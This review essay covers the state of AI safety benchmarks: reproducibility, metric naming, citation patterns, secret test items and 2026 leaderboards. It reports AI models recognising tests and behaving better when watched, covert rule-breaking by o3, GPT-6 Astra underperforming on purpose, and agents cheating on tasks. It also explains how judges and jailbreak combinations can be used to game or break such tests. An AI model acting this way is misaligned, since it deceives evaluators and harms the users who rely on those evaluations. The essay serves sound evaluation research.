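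Of the 195 benchmarks, 137 have a stale code repository. A fixed test is supposed to stay the same, so this matters less than it may seem, but the software around the test changes, and old code can stop working. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code for 31 benchmarks of jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (a model's false statements). The code ran unchanged for 39% of the benchmarks and after repairs for another 29%. The rest had scripts that would not run or no public code.

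Repairs can make results harder to compare. Six of the benchmarks used OpenAI's programming library in a way that broke, or could break, after OpenAI changed the library's interface. When the two researchers testing the code ran into these failures, one rewrote the calls to the library and the other patched around them. Both got the code running, but their versions now differed. If two groups did this separately, they would report results on the same benchmark, and readers couldn't tell that the code was different.

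### One name for several measurements

The catalogue also records how each benchmark defines its metrics. Solanke found that benchmarks often use the same name for different measurements, so two scores can look comparable when they are not.

"Accuracy", for example, nearly always means the number of correct answers divided by the total, but what counts as a correct answer varies. On SimpleQA, accuracy is the share of short factual questions that a model answers correctly; on RuLES, the share of cases in which the model obeys explicit rules; and on GuardEval, the share of prompts that a moderation system puts in the right category. These are different abilities, so nobody could infer a model's accuracy on one benchmark from its accuracy on another.

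"Safety score" is more misleading because it sounds like an overall measure of safety. On NESSiE, the score measures whether a model withholds information it has been told to keep secret. CASTLE gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for individual students, and MedSafetyBench uses a weighted score for medical safety. A hospital that compared one model's safety score on NESSiE with another's on MedSafetyBench could not tell which model was safer for patients.

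The opposite problem occurs when one experiment produces several scores with different names. NESSiE tests models on pairs of cases, one where the model should withhold a piece of information and one where it should give that information to someone entitled to it. It reports a safe score, a helpful score and a joint score for getting both cases right. If a model withholds correctly in 90% of pairs and helps correctly in 85%, its joint score must be between 75% and 85%, depending on how much the failures overlap. The joint score is useful because a model that refuses everything gets zero, but the three scores are not independent evidence.

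Solanke supports these findings with examples but did not count how often names are reused. The catalogue therefore shows that the problem occurs in many kinds of metric, without showing what share of published comparisons it affects.

### AdvBench

A benchmark can be widely adopted without peer review. According to Solanke, AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations but remains an arXiv preprint. It is cited this often even though Souly and colleagues noticed that it contains repetitive requests.

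The citation count overstates how many people have used the AdvBench list. The 2023 paper that introduced it was mainly about the GCG attack, and many researchers presumably cite the paper for the attack. AdvBench was still in regular use in 2026, two years after the release of HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which researchers designed partly to replace such lists.

Peer review does not guarantee a good benchmark. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues treat acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue as one of 46 signs of quality. AdvBench shows that researchers will adopt a benchmark without such acceptance if it arrives early and is easy to use, but it does not show that reviewers would have caught its faults.

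### Which benchmarks get cited

Chu and colleagues also examined whether benchmark papers attract more attention than other safety papers. They compared the 31 benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same three subjects, all released between November 2022 and November 2024. Their main measure was citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

To compare the groups, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta. Imagine picking one benchmark paper and one other paper at random:

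delta = chance that the benchmark paper has more citations per day − chance that it has fewer

Chu and colleagues define delta with the opposite sign, but its size, 0.112, is the same. Ignoring ties, this means the benchmark paper would come out ahead in about 56% of such pairs. The difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65% of pairs, which is consistent with a moderate advantage or none at all.

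Benchmarks did better on GitHub, the site where most researchers share code. Users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and benchmark projects had more stars in about 67% of pairs, a significant difference. This suggests that people value benchmarks as tools, though only papers with public code could be compared. Among benchmark authors, 87% shared code, compared with 44% of other authors.

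Among the benchmarks themselves, author prominence was the strongest predictor of citations. Chu and colleagues measured prominence by the highest h-index on the author list (a researcher with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each), which had a correlation of 0.71 with citations per day. Benchmarks with code that ran also had more citations than those with no accessible code. Formal publication made no significant difference (p = 0.072), which fits the case of AdvBench, although 31 papers are too few to rule out a real effect.

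The link with prominence may exist because well-known researchers build better benchmarks, or because people pay more attention to whatever they release. Cybench's history fits both explanations. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes how students built it under the guidance of three professors, including the computer scientists Percy Liang and Dan Boneh. A student elsewhere might publish an equally good benchmark fairly easily but struggle to get anyone to use it.

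### Does a benchmark help other people publish?

The most important claim for safety research is that benchmarks help people publish methods. Testing it would require comparing how often conferences accept papers that report scores on benchmarks such as HarmBench or JailbreakBench with how often they accept similar papers without such scores.

No central record shows which benchmarks researchers use in later studies, so Chu and colleagues had to rely on citations and stars. Nobody seems to have counted how often reviewers ask for a standard baseline either, though somebody could do so using the reviews that some conferences publish.

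Individual papers show that researchers choose tests with earlier work in mind. *For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026), a paper about a new jailbreak, uses 50 requests from AdvBench as its main test because they remain the most common choice in work on similar attacks. It uses HarmBench as a second test to check whether the conclusions carry over. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports results on AdvBench, HarmBench and two other sets that it calls established. These choices save researchers from defending a new set of prompts. They don't show that a reviewer demanded the tests or that either paper would have been harder to publish without them.

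When NeurIPS announced new rules for 2026, it told authors that a submission to the track "need not 'beat a baseline'". This suggests that authors believe reviewers usually want a better score, which is indirect evidence of what reviewers expect. But the statement is about machine learning in general, and it doesn't show that having a baseline gets safety papers accepted.

The field's history also suggests that researchers can publish without a common baseline. They had written thousands of papers on adversarial examples before RobustBench. Chu and colleagues count nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release, many of them from before HarmBench existed. These totals include unreviewed preprints, and a common test may still help a particular paper get past a sceptical reviewer, but papers were not generally scarce before these benchmarks.

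### Too many benchmarks?

If researchers earn publications and prizes by releasing new benchmarks, they may release so many that results become harder to compare. Duan expected career incentives to produce too few good benchmarks, but Solanke argues that the main problem is now fragmentation. In 2025, 84% of the papers accepted to the NeurIPS track introduced new datasets.

How much harm this does depends on which benchmarks people use. Suppose two research teams each choose four of Solanke's 195 benchmarks at random. The chance that they have at least one in common is

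1 − (191 × 190 × 189 × 188) ÷ (195 × 194 × 193 × 192)

or about 8%. If both teams choose from the seven popular benchmarks instead, they are certain to have at least one in common, because two separate sets of four would require eight. The other 188 benchmarks do little damage to comparability if most researchers ignore them. Many are not rivals anyway, since a test of medical advice and a test of hacking skills answer different questions.

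Papers that use the same popular benchmark may still test different requests, so their scores may not be comparable. The two jailbreak papers from 2026 both use AdvBench and HarmBench, but one uses 50 requests from AdvBench and the other uses all 520. From HarmBench, one uses 80 requests, drawn from the part meant for developing methods, and the other uses 300.

New benchmarks are also the usual remedy for bad ones. If the field had stopped at AdvBench, researchers would have a common test with known faults. But a better test does not automatically replace an older one, because researchers who switch can no longer compare their results with those in earlier papers. A new paper may therefore keep AdvBench as its main test and add HarmBench, so the number of benchmarks grows without the field settling on the better one.

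In response to concerns about how researchers evaluate models, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track Evaluations and Datasets for 2026. The track now welcomes new benchmarks "when scientifically justified", alongside critiques of existing ones, attempts to reproduce results and negative findings. A researcher can therefore publish a paper showing that a popular benchmark is faulty without releasing a new one. NeurIPS sent out the first decisions under these rules in September 2026, so it is too early to say whether fewer new benchmarks will follow.

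Maintenance is still poorly rewarded. Conference acceptance and SafeBench's prizes are both one-time rewards, and Chu and colleagues found no significant link between how actively a benchmark's authors maintained its code and how often others cited the benchmark. They point out that the people who lose time to broken code are often junior researchers, who have little influence over what conferences reward.

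## Surveys and interviews: how benchmarks are built and used

A benchmark is a common baseline only if people run it, and citations and GitHub stars show only that people have noticed it. Some researchers have therefore tallied which tests appear in the documents that companies publish with new models, and others have interviewed the people who build and use benchmarks.

### Open datasets and model releases

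*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, is the widest count of open safety datasets. The team put a list of 44 online in January 2024, asked other researchers for additions, and then checked the references in each dataset's paper. The final count covers 144 text datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024, 102 of them in the last two years of that period. Of the 144, 112 were built only to test models, and 113 are entirely in English. Their creators wrote about half of the datasets by hand, and very few contain ordinary people's conversations with a model.

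Röttger and colleagues looked at the top 50 entries on the popular Chatbot Arena leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 model releases, to find out which of these datasets developers used.

| What the developer published | Releases, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| No safety results | 13 |
| At least some safety results | 16 |
| Results on at least one open dataset | 13 |
| Results on undisclosed in-house data | 11 |
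| Results on in-house data only | 3 |

The releases without safety results included GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list. Only 14 open datasets appeared in any of the 29 releases, and 6 of those appeared once. TruthfulQA appeared in eight releases, BBQ in six, and no other dataset in more than three. The chance that two releases picked at random both had a TruthfulQA result was (8 × 7) ÷ (29 × 28), or about 7%, and for BBQ it was less than 4%. TruthfulQA came closest to being a common baseline, but developers often presented it as a capability test, and Ren and colleagues found that its scores mostly follow capability.

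These figures slightly exaggerate how much developers neglected open datasets. Some of the 144 datasets came out after July 2024, so no developer on the list could have used them, and companies may run tests they don't publish. But independent collections of tests were not much more consistent in their choice of datasets. Nine popular collections, including HELM Safety, drew on 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one collection.

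Röttger and colleagues call for agreed standards of dataset quality and shared procedures for running the tests. They expect more standardisation to make comparisons more meaningful and give companies a reason to build safer models. They also want developers to use newer datasets. The five that developers reported most often all date from 2020 or 2022, and some of them test a model by having it finish a fragment of text, which is not how people use a chatbot.

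### What two leading developers report now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results from both public and in-house tests. Anthropic ran BBQ, the MASK honesty benchmark and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without detection. It also used its own open-source test of political even-handedness, which has 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing points of view. But its main test of harmful requests is an in-house set covering 16 policy areas in seven languages.

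OpenAI also relies on material that outsiders don't have. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with its predecessor on difficult requests from real use and from people hired or invited to attack it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's own alignment tests, some of which the company built after training the model. The card also warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

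Anthropic notes that it routinely updates its in-house tests and that its scores for older models therefore differ from those in earlier system cards. It re-runs the older models on the updated tests so that they can be compared with newer ones. In the September 2026 results, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and the earlier Claude Opus 5 to 96.34%. Those two figures are comparable with each other, but not with figures in an earlier card or from another company.

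BBQ is public and fixed, but Anthropic can no longer learn much from it. On the ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 both scored 100%. On the questions where the passage supplies the answer, they scored 89.9% and 82.1%, but Ren and colleagues found that scores on this half of the benchmark mostly follow capability. Although the questions are fixed, the older models' scores changed slightly when Anthropic updated the software that runs the test.

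An in-house test can also cover the product that people use. Anthropic found that in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the system prompt used on its consumer website. The margins of error are 14 and 7 percentage points respectively, so the difference is probably real. A public benchmark that tests the model without a system prompt would give roughly the first figure, which is useful to a company building its own product on the model but would mislead someone who wants to know how the model behaves on the website.

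### What safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues classified their 210 safety benchmarks by how well people already understood the risks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only predefined known risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 look for new examples of a familiar kind of failure, often with a program that keeps rewriting a prompt until the model fails. Five test for problems already well documented in other parts of machine learning, such as models doing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated. One of them, LLMArena, runs several models together and can reveal behaviour that no single model shows, such as herding.

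Open-ended searches, like adaptive attacks, make scores harder to compare, so the 81% is not necessarily a fault. The field needs both kinds of test, and the survey suggests it has too few open-ended ones.

Only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out. This is harder to excuse, since a paragraph on limitations would take the designers almost no effort. If a company reports a good score on a jailbreak benchmark that doesn't test manipulation over several messages, a reader who doesn't know this may assume that the model resists manipulation in general. The omission is common, since 68% of the benchmarks use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response.

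These percentages depend on how the researchers classified each benchmark by hand, and Yu and colleagues treat them as trends instead of exact measurements.

### Why a pass rate is not a probability of harm

In the same survey, 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or a fail on each item. The score is then the share of items that the model failed, and some designers call this the probability of unsafe behaviour. But the harm that a system can be expected to cause in a year depends on much more:

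expected harm = number of requests × share that are dangerous × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × severity of the harm

A benchmark estimates only the failure rate, and only on prompts that somebody wrote or selected for the test. Those prompts are not a random sample of what users ask.

Yu and colleagues use Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to show how much the second factor matters. They multiply the share of benchmark requests the model did not refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the products printed in the paper don't match its inputs, so the last column here is recalculated from those inputs.

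| Category | Not refused on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The model refused sexual requests more reliably than violent ones, but it would let through about six times as many sexual requests because people make them much more often. The benchmark's failure rates differ by a factor of 9 at most, while the estimates for real use differ by a factor of about 800. The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to handle as the benchmark's. It also leaves out severity, even though one detailed answer about self-harm could do more damage than a thousand explicit stories. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only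 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels.

Another of the paper's examples puts a price on failures. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright requests. Suppose that a medium-sized service receives 3.6 million requests a year, that 1% of them are attempts of this kind, that 0.2% of the failures lead to a legal penalty, and that the average penalty is $31,591. The expected cost is

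3,600,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $31,591 ≈ $13,600 a year

A failure rate that looks negligible can therefore be expensive for a service with hundreds of times more users. But most of the inputs are rough. The 1%, for example, covers all jailbreak-like requests, not just those about copyright. If three inputs were each three times too high, the estimate would be 27 times too high. Yu and colleagues present the estimate as an illustration of scale, not a forecast.

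The researchers also built a small benchmark about American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused an injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT has 59% of the teenage users and Claude 3%. A regulator might reasonably use the burden to decide which company to inspect first, but it doesn't help a parent choose between the two chatbots, since it mostly reflects how many other teenagers use each one.

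### How well designers build benchmarks

A score is even harder to interpret if the benchmark is poorly made. For *BetterBench*, Reuel and colleagues drew up 46 quality criteria from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and other benchmark users. The criteria cover a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. For example, designers should define what they are testing, involve subject experts, explain how to interpret a score, release working code and name a contact person.

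At least two of the researchers scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 0 to 15 points per criterion, with 10 meaning that the benchmark partly met it. The average was 10.7 for design but only 6.1 for implementation. For 14 benchmarks, the designers had neither repeated their tests on the same model nor reported statistical uncertainty, so a reader could not tell a small real difference from noise. Only three benchmarks came with a script that made it easy to reproduce all of the original results.

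A benchmark's quality had little to do with how well known it was. MMLU, which companies routinely report, had the lowest score of the 24. AdvBench is a similar case among safety benchmarks. Only some of the 24, such as BBQ, TruthfulQA and MACHIAVELLI, concern safety, so the percentages in *BetterBench* may not hold for safety benchmarks as a group.

The criteria also don't cover construct validity, which Reuel and colleagues leave to experts in each subject. A benchmark could therefore do well on all 46 and still measure the wrong thing. Every criterion has equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as involving experts, and a designer could raise the total score by meeting the easy criteria first. Reuel and colleagues accept this, arguing that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none.

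### Designers who don't know who uses their tests

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks on subjects including mental health, bias and toxicity. Four worked in industry and one at a university. The participants hoped others would use such benchmarks to measure progress and compare models. One also wanted them to serve as a check on companies, independent of the companies' own work.

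Interviewees who had built benchmarks often did not know whether developers used them. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented and discussed it at a conference, but never found out whether any developer had adopted it. Interviewees in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on internal tests that drew on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), records of real use and user feedback, and they kept changing these tests as their products changed.

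The lack of feedback helps to explain why benchmarks go out of date. Four of the five developers had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. The developer whose benchmark was on Hugging Face had meant to improve it, but saw little reason to without knowing that anyone used it. Another would have needed new data for an update, and it was hard to get.

The participants also differed on how to handle disagreement among the people labelling responses. The developer of the mental-health benchmark held training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring the experts closer to agreement. Another participant thought that a benchmark should record the whole range of opinion, because people in different parts of the world have different stereotypes and ideas of what is safe. Forcing agreement gives each model a single score but may hide real differences in values.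 If a benchmark records the range instead, those differences stay visible, but how two models rank could depend on whose opinion the reader chooses.

Five interviews can show that a problem exists and suggest how it arises. The account of the Hugging Face benchmark, for instance, shows step by step how silence from users can lead a developer to abandon a test. But five interviews can't show how common the problem is. Li and colleagues found the developers through professional contacts and social media, not by random sampling. Even in a random sample, finding that four of five had never updated their benchmark would be compatible with anywhere from 28% to 99% of all developers never having done so. Solanke's larger catalogue provides further evidence of poor maintenance, since most of its benchmarks have stale code.

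The interviews are weaker evidence about the use of benchmarks. A benchmark may have users its developer doesn't know about, because a company can download an open benchmark and run it without telling anyone. The participants' listed specialities also don't include jailbreaks or prompt injection, and benchmarks in those areas, such as HarmBench and AgentDojo, clearly do have users.

### How people use the scores

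For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who used AI benchmarks in their work or had decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy. The interviews were about benchmarks in general, though some participants worked on safety.

All 19 interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. For the researchers, a better score was usually enough to count as progress. One said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published". Another said that reviewers reject papers without benchmark results and are also likely to reject a paper that only introduces a new benchmark. The claim about new benchmarks doesn't fit well with NeurIPS's 2024 acceptance rates, which were about the same for its benchmark track and its main track.

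The first is the most direct testimony that a baseline affects publication, but it is based on a few people's experience, not a count of reviewers' decisions.

People who worked on products and policy mostly used benchmarks as a first filter. A bad score could end a project, which one participant called a "hammer blow", but a good score did not show that a model was ready for release. A software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Another participant, who built safety tests for a company, could not use public ones because the company defined safety by its own policy. A researcher in medical AI found that scores on multiple-choice questions did not predict well how models performed in clinical settings.

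One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing the health of two people. By this analogy, benchmarks are most useful for comparing versions of the same model, such as the model with and without a defence.

The samples were again small and recruited partly through contacts, and people's accounts of their own behaviour may differ from what they do. But Hardy and colleagues and Li and colleagues approached the subject from opposite sides, and both found that people in industry turn to internal tests for important decisions.

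### Ignored, or unsuited to the job?

Public safety benchmarks may fail because companies ignore them. If so, the remedy is to press companies to report a standard set of results. But the benchmarks may instead work well for comparing research and never have been suited to deciding whether to release a model. More reporting would then not change much.

For release decisions, the second explanation fits the evidence better. Anthropic does report BBQ, but it learns little from two scores of 100%. A company deciding on a release needs to know how much harm a particular product might do with its own safeguards and users, and a failure rate on fixed prompts provides only a small part of that information. When the stakes are highest, companies use quite different evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, describes how teams of experts tried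 difficult biology tasks with the model's help and graders rated their reports. Anthropic then decided that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. This is a drawback of relying on internal evidence, and it is why the first explanation is still somewhat convincing. A company that designs, runs and interprets its own tests can be lenient with itself, and outsiders can't easily tell. Public benchmarks let outsiders collect some independent evidence without the company's permission. But they usually can't test a model until the company has released it, when a bad result is too late to prevent the release.

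The second explanation also overstates how well benchmarks work in research. Public benchmarks should be used to compare methods, but many do it badly. The researchers Hardy and colleagues interviewed were satisfied with benchmarks as a measure of progress, but many published defences and jailbreaks did much worse when other people re-tested them. One possible reason is that most of the benchmarks covered in *BetterBench* give no estimate of noise.

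Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST, the US standards institute, could collect information on which benchmarks companies use and pass it to the benchmark developers. Companies could also publish outlines of their internal methods without releasing the tests. If they said which public benchmarks they had tried and why they dropped them, benchmark developers would know whether to fix a test, retire it or leave it to researchers.

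## What is gained and lost by making test items public

When a company tests its own model in private, everyone else has to trust the result. If the prompts are public, anyone can repeat the test to check it. But public prompts also let developers prepare their models for the test, so some of the newest safety rankings keep most or all of their prompts secret.

### What outsiders can do with public items

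AIMS's *XSTest*, an online analysis by researchers at Stanford University, reused the responses that HELM Safety had released for one test of over-refusal. The data cover 81 models and 450 prompts, or 36,450 responses. The researchers fitted a simple version of item response theory, with one number for each model and one for each prompt, to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest. Given one pass and one fail from the remaining responses, it assigned the pass a higher probability of passing about 90% of the time. Because the individual responses were public, the researchers could do this without running any of the models.

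Outsiders also find faults in public prompts, such as AdvBench's repeated requests for bomb-making instructions.

Designers may have to weaken their prompts before they can publish them. In 2024 the consortium MLCommons released all 43,090 prompts of a trial safety benchmark. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* that they left out specialised terms so that they could share the prompts openly, even though this made the test less effective. They also did not identify the models or release their responses, which might have named criminal hacking sites, so outsiders could not check the published scores even with all the prompts.

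### Contamination, tuning and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Sinha and Croak (2023) warned in *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* that developers might already have trained on open safety tests, often by accident. Companies collect much of their training text from the web, which also contains public test prompts and the papers that quote them.

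A model can memorise the answers to a maths quiz. A list of harmful requests usually has no answer key, but a model can still learn to refuse particular wordings. It may then refuse a test prompt but comply when the same request is worded differently, so its score improves without any gain in safety.

Developers can also tune a model to a known test on purpose. Vidgen and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent this. With jailbreaks, tuning can be as simple as blocking the published text. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the nonprofit FAR.AI that drew on public jailbreaks. The researchers mostly rewrote them, because developers patch exact attacks that circulate widely. The rewritten versions still broke two of the four leading models in the main comparison. The original wording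 would probably have made those two look safer than they were.

When test items are public, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether a model has improved or has merely been trained on them. They can check by creating new items in the same way and comparing scores on the old and new sets, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet.

A test can become saturated without contamination or tuning, simply because models improve. AIMS marks both XSTest and its own *Anthropic Red Team* as saturated. The latter is a set of 995 prompts from people's attempts to make a model misbehave. On a test with 450 prompts, models that score 98% and 99% differ by only four or five responses. A saturated test can't rank good models, though it can still reveal an unusually bad one.

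### When a model recognises a test

Keeping prompts secret prevents memorisation, but a model may still recognise a test it has never seen if the scenario seems artificial or offers a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model said it suspected it was being tested. It generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

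In the same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described training that cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. The trained model also more often mentioned that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

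Suppose that a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the prompts and gives unsafe responses to a share u of the requests that it takes to be real, then

measured unsafe rate = (1 − r) × u

Suppose two models always respond safely to test prompts they recognise. Model A responds unsafely to 10% of the prompts it doesn't recognise, and it recognises 80% of the benchmark, so its measured rate of unsafe responses is 2%. Model B responds unsafely to 5% of prompts and recognises none of the benchmark, so its measured rate is 5%. Model A looks safer on the benchmark, but it gives unsafe responses to real users twice as often. Developers can report how often a model mentions being tested, but this gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

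A model can also do worse on purpose. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed catching GPT-6 Astra underperforming on safety research tasks. A published score may therefore be too high or too low, and hiding the prompts fixes neither problem.

### How MLCommons closed its test

Vidgen and colleagues expected later versions of their benchmark not to be fully open. The next version, AILuminate, has a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that they drew both sets at random from the same pool. Anyone can download 1,200 of the practice prompts, which is a tenth of that set and 5% of the total. MLCommons supplies the rest of the practice set on request and keeps the official set confidential. However, MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide to the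 tests, describes the free prompts as a sample of the official set. If the guide is right, a tenth of the official set is public.

MLCommons also does not disclose the final make-up of the judge, which combines several language models. A developer with a copy could use it to screen every response and show users a refusal in place of any response it flagged. The product would then get a perfect score while still giving users every unsafe response that the judge missed.

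The software is open source, so anyone can run the free prompts on a model and score the responses with an open judge such as Llama Guard. But MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing unofficial results, including those from the free prompts. This rule presumably stops companies from advertising flattering practice scores, but it also makes AILuminate a poor baseline for research papers, because a researcher with a new defence can test it in private but needs an official run to report the score. The guidelines also forbid comparing AILuminate results with those of other benchmarks.

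For official results, MLCommons grades a model by dividing its rate of unsafe responses by that of a reference system, which MLCommons chooses from the safest fairly small open models.

| Grade | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
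| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

If the reference rate is 2%, a model with a rate of 0.9% is graded Very Good. If better open models later lower the reference rate to 1%, the same model is graded only Good. This encourages developers to keep improving, but it means grades from different dates may not be comparable.

The top grade allows at most 12 unsafe responses out of 12,000, or 0.1%. Ghosh and colleagues designed the judge to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. Even if it flagged only one safe response in 500, a flawless model would be rated 0.2% unsafe and miss the top grade. The other grades are more reliable because the same bias affects the reference system.

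### Three rankings from 2026

At the start of December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a ranking that relies entirely on private items. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan publishes the results and the data behind its charts but keeps the items secret so that they stay out of training data. It collects attacks through public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the latest, held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Unlike a fixed public list, such contests keep supplying new attacks.

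One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some readers might call this careless rather than dishonest, but they can't see the exact instructions they would need to decide.

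FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, measures how hard it is to find a "universal" jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as one that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, such as a fictional setting or a coded message, and recombined them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert. To save money, they first ran each combination on eight requests per field and dropped those that failed on more than half. They ran the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, then ran those that passed this second round on all 72.

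| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The zeros do not show that no combination works. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so finding none is barely compatible with 300,000 that work. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, therefore calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

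FAR.AI released enough detail for outsiders to find another weakness. Its judge matched human labels on 89% of 600 responses but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If it missed that share for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and would not count as universal. The miss rate probably varies between attacks, but the leaderboard may well undercount universal jailbreaks, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. Based on the judge's error rates for each model, they conclude that this does not affect comparisons between models.

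The public report omits details that could help attackers. Governments, AI developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version, but a student with a new defence would struggle to repeat the test.

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a score that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which adds common jailbreak techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias and manipulation because the right response is often a matter of opinion. This should reduce disputes over scoring, but a good score provides no information about the omitted subjects.

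One of the public evaluations is based on *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), which contains 500 adversarial prompts, each with its own marking guide. Outsiders can run these prompts, but their results may differ from those in the index unless they use the same judge and settings.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, including any filters, and runs open models without filters. Testing open models this way is realistic for misuse, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. It is less fair to a business that would keep the provider's filters on, as Ghosh and colleagues advise users of open models to do.

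### Who has to be trusted

| Ranking | What an outsider can check | Who can run a new method on it | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | The rules, the software and 1,200 prompts | Anyone in private, but only MLCommons for a publishable result | MLCommons, for the official prompts and the judge |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | The results and chart data | Gray Swan | Gray Swan, for the items and the scoring |
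| AI Security Leaderboard | The method and the judge's error rates | FAR.AI, and perhaps researchers with the full report | FAR.AI, for the attacks and the responses |
| Safety Index | The four public evaluations | Anyone, on those four | Artificial Analysis, for its own test and for how it ran the others |

Trust matters more when the tester has business with the companies it tests. Gray Swan advertises testing and protection for leading AI developers in *Research-First AI Security*, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* it offers them findings they can cite when they release a model. FAR.AI has helped developers improve their safeguards, according to its *model evaluation* page. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both develop models, helped write the list of risks behind the Safety Index. None of this shows that any score is wrong, and people who work with developers may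 understand the models better. But if the items are secret, an outsider can't rule out favouritism by rerunning the test.

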